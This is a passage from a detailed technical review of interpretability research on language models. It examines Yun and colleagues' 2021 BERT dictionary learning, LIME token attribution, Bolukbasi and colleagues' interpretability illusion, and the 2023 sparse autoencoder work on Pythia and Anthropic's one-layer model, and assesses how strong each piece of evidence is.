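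Yun and colleagues found that factors with an early peak, which they called low-level, usually correspond to a particular meaning of a word. Most factors that peak after layer 6 are either mid-level, corresponding to patterns in phrases and sentences, or high-level, corresponding to patterns over longer stretches of text. The curves of mid-level and high-level factors look alike, so the researchers had to read the top-activating examples to tell them apart. credwood suggested developing an automatic rule to distinguish them.

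The appendix shows the curves of 16 low-level and 16 mid-level factors. The low-level curves peak early and then decline slowly, while the mid-level curves climb slowly towards the later layers. Yun and colleagues took the smoothness as a sign that BERT keeps a strong early feature to the end, with less weight as new features join it. They also calculated the score for individual coordinates of the hidden state and found no clear pattern, which suggests that the smooth curves are not simply a product of averaging the 1,000 largest values.

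However, a smooth curve does not show that a factor has the same meaning at every layer. The 1,000 largest weights can belong to different words at each layer, and the score would not reflect this. For one factor, the top examples at layer 0 include "left" in several senses, while those at layer 4 all use it to mean "departed". The score also measures how strong a factor can become, not how often it is active, so a factor with 1,000 strong examples could have the same score as one with a million. Finally, longer vectors tend to need larger weights, so if BERT's hidden states are longer at some layers, every curve will tend to rise at those layers.

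### Finding the tokens behind an activation

A factor's top-activating examples show where its weight is large, but not which of the surrounding words made it large. To identify those words, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a method for explaining any classifier's predictions that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME treats the system as a black box, changes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results.

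To apply it, Yun and colleagues chose a passage, a position in it, a layer and a factor. They made many copies of the passage and replaced random tokens in each with BERT's placeholder for an unknown word. For each copy, they ran BERT, solved for the sparse code at the chosen position and recorded the factor's weight. They also recorded each copy as a list with a one for every token they kept and a zero for every token they replaced.

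They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the factor's weight from the list of ones and zeros. The regression gives each token a coefficient, which they used as the token's contribution to the activation. For example, if masking "born" lowers the factor's weight by 4 whatever else is masked, "born" gets a coefficient of about 4. They penalised the squares of the coefficients, which keeps the estimates stable when there are many tokens and few copies.

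The regression gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original passage, as measured by the cosine similarity between the copy's list of ones and zeros and a list of all ones. For a passage of 20 tokens with 5 masked, the similarity is √(15/20), or about 0.87. After the first run, Yun and colleagues selected the tokens with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and ran the whole procedure a second time on those tokens alone.

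Their figures colour each token by its coefficient, red for positive and green for negative. A negative coefficient means the factor's weight tends to rise when the token is masked. Yun and colleagues found the green tokens hard to interpret, and suggested that these tokens are parts of the context that conflict with the factor's pattern.

LIME works less well when a factor depends on a combination of tokens, because a linear regression adds up separate contributions. Suppose a factor has a weight of 6 when two tokens are both present and 0 otherwise. Masking either token removes the whole activation. But if each token is masked in half the copies and all copies count equally, the regression gives each token a coefficient of 3, the same as if each contributed half on its own. This matters because Yun and colleagues relied on LIME mainly for high-level factors, including one that responds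 to repeated phrases, and a repetition needs two matching pieces of text. The coefficients can still show which parts of a passage are involved, but not how they combine.

### The 2021 text and the 2023 revision

Yun and colleagues revised their preprint in April 2023, the year researchers began to publish sparse autoencoders for language models. They did not add any of the method with hindsight, because the 2021 texts already describe all of it.

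The version in the proceedings of DeeLIO, an online workshop held on 10 June 2021, already contains the sparse coding model, the argument for a shared dictionary, the use of FISTA, the importance score and the LIME regression. Its abstract links to the code. The ten-page paper refers to an appendix for the training details, but the proceedings do not include it, so this version does not give the batch size, the word-frequency correction, the value of λ or the computing time.

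The appendix to the March 2021 preprint gives these details. The revision by Yun and colleagues gives the same settings, and its main text closely follows the workshop version. Synced (2021), an AI news outlet, published an independent account of the shared dictionary and the importance scores on 5 April 2021, two months before the workshop. Anyone claiming priority for the method can therefore cite the workshop paper for its design and the March preprint for its settings.

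The changes between March and June 2021 mostly made the presentation more careful. In March, Yun and colleagues wrote that all the top-activating words in their table of low-level factors had a single sense. By June they had changed this to "nearly all" and noted an exception, a factor for "light" whose examples include both light as illumination and a light-brown car. They also acknowledged that readers might suspect them of cherry-picking, and referred them to the online collection of factors to check.

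## What the 2021 BERT dictionary showed, and how strong the evidence was

Yun and colleagues described three levels of factor and gave weaker evidence for each higher level. At the word level, they compared a factor with labels from human annotators. For sentence patterns, they counted how many of a factor's top-activating examples matched a description, and for one factor they also edited a sentence and measured how the factor's weight changed. For longer passages, they had only examples and LIME maps showing which tokens contributed.

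### The verb "left"

The best-tested factor is number 30. Its top examples in the main text cover several senses of "left" at layer 0, but only the sense "departed" at layer 4. Yun and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT separates the uses of "left" in its first few layers.

They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word. They took the sentences containing "left" and separated its uses as a verb from other uses, such as "left hand". At layer 0, the average weight of factor 30 was the same for both groups. At layer 2 it was higher for the verb uses, and at layer 4 the gap was wider, with little overlap between the groups.

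They then used the weight at layer 4 to classify each occurrence with a logistic regression, which has the form

p(verb) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aα + b)))

Here α is the weight of factor 30 on that occurrence of "left", and a and b are numbers that the regression fits to labelled examples. If a were 2 and b were −5, for example, a weight of 4 would give a probability of 95% and a weight of 1 a probability of 5%. The classifier labels the word a verb when the probability is above one half, which in this example means a weight above 2.5, so with only one input the regression does little more than set a cut-off.

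| Is "left" a verb here? | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of "verb" answers that are right) and recall (the share of verbs that the classifier finds). Yun and colleagues concluded that factor 30 alone tells the uses of "left" apart better than two classifiers trained with labels.

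That conclusion overrates the factor. The regression was also trained on labels, although it had only two numbers to fit. It answered a yes-or-no question about one word, while a tagger must choose among many parts of speech for every word in a sentence. The lead over fine-tuned BERT is also tiny. If the test included 300 verbs, one error more or less would change F1 by nearly 0.2 points, which is the whole difference. The paper reports neither the number of occurrences nor the F1 of a classifier that always answers "verb". If two-thirds of the occurrences were verbs, that classifier would score 80.

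A fairer comparison would give the same regression a different input from layer 4, such as a random direction or the best single coordinate of the hidden state. If either scored close to 96.5, the result would be stronger evidence about BERT's hidden states than about the dictionary. Even so, the classifier does very well for one input, and dictionary learning produced that input without labels.

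The test also measured part of speech, whereas the claim was about meaning. Yun and colleagues defined the factor's sense as "leaving, exiting" and wrote that its top 1,000 examples at layer 4 all have this sense. Their appendix prints 15 of these examples, and three do not fit: a man left everything to his son, an author had left a story unfinished, and a government had left thousands unemployed. All 15 use "left" as a verb, so "the verb 'left'" is a better name for the factor, and it is also the name the Brown corpus supports.

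The only evidence for the other word-level factors is lists of examples, which vary in quality. Besides the light-brown car, the exceptions among the 15 appendix examples for the "light" factor include a light-industrial building, two mentions of a toy company called Early Light, and three figurative uses such as "a sympathetic light". This factor seems to follow the word more than its meaning. A factor for vegetation is more encouraging because its examples include both "plant" and "tree", which a direction that responded only to spelling would not group together.

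### Patterns within a sentence

For ten of the sentence-level factors, Yun and colleagues looked at the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and recorded the percentage that matched the factor's description.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
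| Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consecutive years, as in football seasons | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A person's job and name before a paraphrase | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
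| US places written as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

The average rises from 44% at layer 4 to 93% at layer 10. The unit-conversion factor is the only one still at zero at layer 6. It responds to phrases such as "56 inches (140 cm)", but its top 200 examples at layers 4 and 6 contain only pieces of a conversion, such as numbers and parentheses. Yun, Chen and their co-authors inferred that the pattern builds up over several layers, and said that linguistic knowledge would not have led them to expect it.

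The low scores are useful because they show that a description can fail. "Unit conversion in parentheses" is specific enough to match none of the 200 examples at one layer and nearly all of them at another. "Something unfortunate happened" is much looser. Encyclopedia articles often mention deaths, fires, injuries and defeats, so a score of 100% for it is hard to judge without knowing how many randomly chosen sentences would also match.

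The percentages also cover only the strongest examples. Suppose a text contains 10,000 unit conversions and the factor is active on 500 of them. Its top 200 examples could all be conversions, giving a score of 100%, even though the factor misses 95% of the conversions. The factor could also activate more weakly on thousands of pieces of unrelated text without changing the score. The Brown corpus test avoided both problems by including every occurrence of "left", whatever its weight.

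Some factors develop less steadily across layers than the unit-conversion factor. The score for consecutive years rises from 0 to 100%, falls to 85%, then rises to 95.5%. The score for "city, state" falls between layers 6 and 10, and more than a third of the top examples for institutions still do not fit at layer 10. The drops in score mean that a factor's meaning is not always fixed once it has emerged.

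### Editing a sentence

Yun and colleagues tested one sentence-level factor, factor 35, which is supposed to respond to consecutive adjectives. One of its top examples comes from a review of an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They changed this sentence in several ways and measured the factor's weight at layer 8.

| Input | Weight of factor 35 |
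|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Four other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Four negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives deleted | 7.8 |
| Four neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence about a game | 0.0 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |

They concluded that the weight is higher the closer a sentence is to the pattern. That is broadly right, but the weights do not quite fit the name "consecutive adjectives". After the deletion, only "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" remains, and the weight is 7.8. The neutral version still has a run of four adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") before "silly", so a factor for runs of adjectives should give it a higher weight, but its weight is only 6.2.

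The factor may respond partly to opinion. Words such as "delightful" and "boring" express an opinion, while "electronic" mostly describes a genre. Every sentence with a high weight comes from a review or imitates one. A sentence describing a man as "tall, thin and elderly" would help separate the two explanations, because it has the adjectives but does not resemble a review. The unrelated sentence is less informative because it lacks the adjectives, the opinion and the subject matter.

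This was still a better test than reading more top examples, because the weights could have contradicted the description, and to some extent they did. Each edit takes a minute to write, so repeating the test for the other factors would have taken little extra work, but the researchers published it for only this one.

### Patterns across longer passages

The main text shows two factors for longer patterns, with two examples of each. One of them, factor 297, is a "repetitive pattern detector". In one example, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, and in the other, a phrase about airline passengers appears three times. Yun and colleagues suggested that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at layer 10 regardless of their content. Such detection would be more abstract than any pattern in the sentence-level table, all of which involve particular kinds of words.

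The longer list in the appendix is less clear-cut. Some passages repeat whole phrases, as in a list of music textbooks with almost the same title. Others repeat only names, as in the plot summary of a fantasy novel in which two villains keep reappearing. Most encyclopedia passages of that length repeat the name of their subject, so a reader looking for repetition will nearly always find some. Counting the repetition in random passages of the same length would help show whether these passages are unusual. A more direct test would be to paste a phrase into a passage a second time and check whether the weight rises.

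Factor 322 responds to the openings of biographies. The LIME maps give high scores to names, dates of birth, relatives and careers, and Yun and colleagues argued that BERT combines these simpler details into the larger pattern. Most of the roughly 20 passages in the appendix fit this description. One runs from the end of an article on trout fishing into the start of a West Virginia politician's biography, because the text samples ignore article boundaries. But two come from sections on marriage and children in the middle of a biography, so the factor may respond to dates and family relationships wherever they occur together.

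Wikipedia biographies also follow a formula, with a name, dates in brackets, and an occupation, then a section on early life. So the examples cannot show whether factor 322 would activate on a biography that opens differently, such as an obituary or the first page of a memoir.

### The choice and naming of factors

Yun and colleagues chose about 25 factors to name in the main text and appendix, roughly one in 20 of the 532 that readers can look up online. They did not report what share of all factors has a clear pattern, how large the reconstruction error was, or how the factors compared with random directions. Their only baseline was the individual coordinates of the hidden states, which they described as not meaningful, without giving numbers. A later blog post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared dictionary features with several baselines using automated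 scores.

The online collection partly answers the charge of cherry-picking. It lists 200 examples for each factor and layer and lets readers pick a random factor from each level, so a sceptical reader could draw 50 factors and count how many make sense. But the paper doesn't include such a count, which would be stronger evidence.

Some of the printed names are broader than the examples. All 15 appendix examples for the "past tense" factor are about publications, critics and companies that ranked, rated, described or released something, such as *Rolling Stone* ranking a song or Columbia Records releasing a single. A general past-tense factor should also have examples such as "walked" or "died". The examples for the "male name" factor include the Latin names of a mushroom and a dinosaur. Many of the others contain "Jr.", "Sr." or a middle initial, so the factor may respond to those.

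The lists also contain fewer independent examples than their length suggests. The 15 examples for "doing something again" come from only ten sentences, because five sentences appear twice with slightly different beginnings or endings. Of the 15 examples for African names, six mention the same man, Mwanga, and apparently come from one article about an album. Yun and colleagues wrote that a factor's top 1,000 vectors come from 1,000 different sequences, but they may have counted overlapping stretches of text as different sequences. If the top 200 examples behind the percentages also repeat sentences, a score of 100% could be based on far fewer than 200 separate sentences.

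### How top examples can mislead

Reading top examples has a deeper problem, which applies even to a long list without repeats. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the same lowercase version of BERT base, a month after the dictionary preprint appeared. They asked whether individual coordinates of BERT's hidden states, which they called neurons, have meanings, and did not discuss dictionary learning.

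Bolukbasi and his co-authors collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special token to the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final hidden state to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and his co-authors used that state, a vector of 768 numbers. For each coordinate, they ranked the sentences within each source and read the ten with the highest values.

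For coordinate 221, the top sentences from each of three datasets share a clear theme, but the three themes are unrelated. The top Quora questions all ask about the meaning of a song, which alone would suggest that the coordinate represents songs or song titles. The top sentences from the Wikipedia passages start with a date and report an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. The top sentences from the novels describe someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

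To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences and record any pattern they saw. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. Some sets were the top sentences for a coordinate, some were the top sentences for a random direction, and the rest were drawn at random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
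|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences for a direction do have something in common, because annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in the random sentences. But the top sentences for a random direction were as likely to share a pattern as those for one of BERT's own coordinates, so a clear pattern does not show that a direction is special. The coordinates also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources.

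Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its vector. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours with a shared theme. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns; one recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

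The first two reasons are easier to picture on a map. Suppose Quora questions fill one town and Wikipedia sentences fill another, and in both towns texts on similar topics are on the same street. The ten questions furthest east in the first town may all be about music, and the ten sentences furthest east in the second may all be about history. Music need not become more common as one travels east, either within the first town or from one town to the other, but someone who visited only the first town might conclude that "east" means music.

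They also found directions that are consistently related to words. They sorted the sentences in each source into five groups by their value on a coordinate, then checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of tokens and coordinates, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce in four sources at once. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but top examples from one source are a poor way to identify them.

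### What this means for the dictionary

Yun and colleagues inferred almost every factor's meaning from its top examples, and the passages they printed appear to come from Wikipedia alone. The names they gave the factors could therefore depend on that source. A factor that responds to consecutive football seasons in an encyclopedia might respond to something quite different in novels, which rarely mention them.

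Learning the dictionary from the same text could make this worse. Training favors directions that help reconstruct many vectors while keeping the weights small. If a corpus has a tight cluster of reviews that rank songs, a direction pointing at that cluster will be useful for reconstruction. That direction would describe well how BERT represents that corpus, but it might not mean the same thing in other text.

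There are also reasons to think the dictionary is less vulnerable than the coordinates and random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one vector for each sentence at the last layer, whereas the dictionary describes a vector for each token. They looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there as well, but they left token vectors for future work. A small cluster can also more easily produce a theme shared by ten sentences than one shared by 200, even allowing for repeats. Finally, a random direction has some value for every sentence, while most factors have a weight of zero on any given token. Because factors compete to explain each vector, a factor should be active on fewer unrelated things.

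These differences make the illusion less likely, but measuring by how much would require an experiment with random directions, several sources of text, and annotators who did not know which examples came from the dictionary. Yun and colleagues used none of these. Most of their named factors are therefore plausible hypotheses about what BERT represents, based on one kind of text.

The result for "left" is much stronger evidence. The Brown corpus is a different source from the text in the examples, and the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The corpus's labels come from annotators who were not studying BERT. If factor 30 had reflected only a cluster of Wikipedia sentences, it would probably not have separated the verbs so cleanly in another collection. But "left" is only one of the thousands of words in BERT's vocabulary, and probably an easy one, because grammar usually makes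 it clear whether it is a verb.

The edited sentences also partly avoid this problem, since the researchers did not pick them for their high weights. Factor 35 kept most of its activation after all four adjectives were replaced, so it does not depend on those particular words. But the edited sentences are still review text, so they cannot show what the factor does in other kinds of text.

As with Berend's results, neither test shows that BERT uses the directions when it predicts words. A classifier can read the part of speech of "left" from a weight at layer 4 even if the later layers get the same information from somewhere else or don't use that direction at all. In all their experiments, Yun and colleagues changed the text or read the weights. They never changed a factor inside the model, so their evidence is only about what the hidden states contain.

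## The sparse autoencoders of 2023: Pythia's residual stream and Anthropic's one-layer model

In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models. They changed features inside the model, which Yun and colleagues had not done, and compared the features' scores with those of directions found by other methods. Their architecture came from an interim report of December 2022, whose successful results were all on artificial data.

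### Recovering known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had appeared three months earlier. They wanted to know whether a simple algorithm could find features that a network stores in superposition. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they started with data made from directions they had chosen.

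The researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Each artificial vector was a weighted sum of about five of these directions, with weights between 0 and 1. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as they expected of features in a real model.

Their autoencoder has one hidden layer. The encoder multiplies the input by a learned matrix, adds a learned bias and sets negative values to zero, which gives the sparse code. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to rebuild the input. Training minimises much the same objective as in the earlier sparse coding work.

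To measure recovery, they found the closest learned direction to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many entries as there were features.

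The researchers were slightly surprised that the autoencoder found the true directions, because training rewards it only for rebuilding vectors from few directions. When the sparsity penalty was too low, it rebuilt the vectors accurately from the wrong directions. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is correct. The toy data was built as sparse sums, so the experiment shows that the method works if a model's activations have that structure, but not that they do.

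### The first attempts on language models

For a more realistic test, Sharkey and colleagues trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied the autoencoder to it. They described the data as feed-forward activations, which have 1,024 dimensions. But when they discussed the resources required, they mentioned storing 15 million residual stream vectors of 256 dimensions, so it is unclear which activations they used.

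They had no true directions to compare against, so they looked for indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. In the toy data, some entries stopped activating on any input ("died") once the dictionary had more entries than there were features. They also expected dictionaries of different sizes to agree best when the smaller one was the right size, because only one of the many possible dictionaries is correct.

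Neither sign was clear for the language model. No entries died even in a dictionary of 102,400, and the average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. The second sign may have been unreliable. Robert Huben pointed out in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) that even on the toy data, agreement seemed to peak at half the correct size. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, and that these also appear in every larger dictionary.

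The lack of dead entries led Sharkey and colleagues to suggest, very tentatively, that the model might have more than 100,000 features. In a later retrospective, Sharkey regretted giving a number. He called the language-model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training. He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of dictionary entries, because making the dictionary eight times larger then cuts the penalty on each weight to an eighth, and researchers have to retune it for each size.

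Work over the next six months used even smaller models. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) studied a model with a 16-dimensional residual stream. It tentatively estimated that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features, with about 600 of them easy to label. In June, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated the toy result with public code, because the original code was proprietary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) then studied a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream.

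### The Pythia autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They applied the method to models that others had trained and released. Sharkey supervised the project. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024 with Huben as first author, so it is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open language models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters. The smaller has 6 layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. They considered their approach similar to that of Yun and colleagues, but trained a separate dictionary for each layer.

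The autoencoder consists of two equations:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is a hidden state, c is its sparse code and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix M is one feature direction, and b contains one bias for each feature. The encoder and decoder share M (tied weights), so the same direction is used to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. Tied weights also halve the memory the autoencoder needs, and Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights did not reduce performance on the residual stream.

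The dictionary from the earlier sparse coding example shows how the encoder works. Its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (1.2, 1.6). Multiplying the vector by M gives its overlap with each direction, which is 1.2, 1.6 and 2. In practice the learned biases are always negative, so each acts as a threshold that the overlap has to exceed. With biases of −1.6, −1.6 and −0.5, the sums are −0.4, 0 and 1.5. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, leaving a code of (0, 0, 1.5). FISTA reached the same code after many iterations, although I chose these biases to suit this one vector.

 

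Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

This is the earlier sparse coding objective without the ½ and with α in place of λ. Unlike the formula in the interim report, it does not divide the penalty by the dictionary size. Sharkey recalled that co-author Logan Smith had spotted the problem with that division during the project. Each row of M has length 1, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues capped the length of their directions.

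To train a dictionary, Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and saved the hidden states at one layer. They trained on 5 million to 50 million of these vectors, going through them one to three times. Each training run took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card.

Training the Pythia autoencoders required choosing the strength of the sparsity penalty, α, and the number of features. Raising α made the codes sparser and the reconstructions worse, with no sudden change at any value. "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" takes this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up the activations. On the residual stream, dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some features died.

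### Automated interpretability scores

A dictionary with thousands of features is too large to check by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues scored features with an automated method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2023. In this method, one language model describes a feature and another tests the description.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scores each feature by how well a written description predicts its activations. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded the feature's activation on every token. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations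 and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a feature's real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, even though the prediction misses one of the two active tokens. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a useless description would score about 0.

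The paper lists the first five features from the layer 1 dictionary. Their order is arbitrary, so nobody picked them for being easy to interpret.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
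| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

These scores are modest. The description with the highest score covers two or three unrelated things, so a feature can score high without having a single meaning. A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be hard to interpret or GPT-4 may have described it poorly.

The scores are more useful for comparing methods. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of their dictionaries and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the raw coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, and ICA finds directions along which the distribution of values is as unlike a bell curve as possible.

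In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the dictionary features scored far higher than all the alternatives, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as ICA, the best alternative, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely better than the other methods. One possible reason is that late features are easier to describe by the tokens they make the model predict, and GPT-4 described them using only the text that activated them. Sparse autoencoders may also work less well in late layers, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

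The raw coordinates scored no better than random directions, in line with what Bolukbasi and colleagues had found for BERT with human annotators.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the comparison was fair. A random or PCA direction is active for about half of all vectors, whereas a dictionary feature is active only above its threshold, which could make it easier to describe. They therefore allowed only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active at once, matching the average for a dictionary. The difference in the number of active directions explained only a small part of the gap. They also scored random fragments alone, because half of the original test fragments had high activations, which makes them easy to tell apart from the rest. All the scores fell, but the dictionary features still did better, especially in early layers.

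Dictionaries with fewer features than the model has dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger, overcomplete ones, although the larger ones reconstructed the vectors more accurately. If Yun and colleagues' dictionary really had only 532 factors, its size alone would be no reason to expect them to be less interpretable.

This evidence is broader than the 2021 paper's because it covers features that nobody selected and includes a comparison with other directions. It still does not rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. The descriptions came from top-activating examples, and the test fragments came from the same collection of web pages, so a feature could score well on them and respond to something else in novels.

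### Swapping features inside the model

An interpretability score measures whether a feature's activations are predictable, not whether the model uses the feature. To test whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state with values from a different input and observe how its predictions change.

They chose the indirect object identification task. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in the prompt, it should continue with "Vanessa". They measured how many features they had to swap to make the model treat the first prompt like the second.

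They ran the model on the "Vanessa" sentence and saved its feature weights at one layer. They then ran it on the "Bob" sentence up to that layer, changed the hidden state at each token and let the model finish. The change is

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

The sum covers only the features chosen for swapping. For each feature, cⱼ is its weight in the "Bob" sentence, c̄ⱼ is its weight in the "Vanessa" sentence and fⱼ is its direction. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 with "Bob" and 0 with "Vanessa", and another has weights of 0 and 2. Swapping both subtracts three times the first direction and adds twice the second. The rest of the hidden state does not change, including anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

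They measured the result with the KL divergence, which is zero if the edited model's predictions exactly match those for the "Vanessa" sentence and grows as they differ. ACDC, an existing search algorithm, ordered the features so that each additional swap would usually bring the predictions closer. They averaged the effect over 50 examples and repeated the search for PCA components.

At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the dictionary needed fewer swaps than PCA to reach the same divergence, and it changed the hidden states less in total. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity rather than from the autoencoder itself. However, a higher penalty limited how close the predictions could get to the target, because sparser dictionaries leave out more of the hidden state.

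The experiment shows that these directions carry information the model uses to choose a name, which the 2021 paper had not tested. But PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because its components capture as much variation as possible and there is no particular reason a few of them should separate one name from another. The patching comparison did not include ICA, which had been the strongest alternative in the interpretability scores.

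### The apostrophe and the closing parenthesis

Cunningham and colleagues also examined what text activates individual features and which predictions those features affect. One feature is active almost entirely on apostrophes, with some weak activations on other punctuation. When they removed it from the residual stream, the prediction that fell most was "s", as in "Dave's" or "let's". Other features are active on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so the dictionary separates apostrophes by context.

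The raw coordinate that best represents apostrophes is much less specific than the apostrophe feature. Apostrophes make up a large share of its highest values but very few of its middle and low ones. Checking the whole range of values avoids one weakness of top-activating examples, but it only works for features that respond to a small set of tokens. The researchers also went looking for an apostrophe feature, so the one they found shows what a good feature looks like, not a typical one.

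Another example, a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M, is active on text inside parentheses, and its direction corresponds to predicting various forms of the closing parenthesis. To find out what activates it, 20 contexts were collected in which its activation was at least half its maximum. The previous layer's features were then removed one at a time and ranked by how much each removal reduced the parenthesis feature's activation. Repeating this for the most important features in each earlier layer produced a tree of causes.

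Many features in the tree have similar meanings at successive layers and often point in similar directions, even though the dictionaries were trained separately. This supports Yun and colleagues' idea that a direction can persist through the layers. However, the tree describes only strong activations, and removing one feature at a time can miss a cause when another feature makes up for its removal.

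### What the reconstruction leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much their dictionaries missed by replacing the hidden states at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions and running the remaining layers on them. The model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so that probability fell from 4% to 2.5%.

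This is a large loss from replacing one layer, and the missing information could matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The paper at least measures the loss, whereas the 2021 paper reported no reconstruction error.

The method also worked less well on feed-forward activations, where many features died. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The surviving features were often more interpretable than the neurons, but in some dictionaries too few survived to be overcomplete. Fewer features died when the encoder and decoder used different matrices.

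### Anthropic's one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported much better results on feed-forward activations. They trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile and used activations from the 512 neurons in the middle of its feed-forward block, rather than from the residual stream. Alammar had grouped the same kind of activations with NMF.

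One neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied the one with 4,096 features most closely. They excluded 168 features that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million, leaving 3,636.

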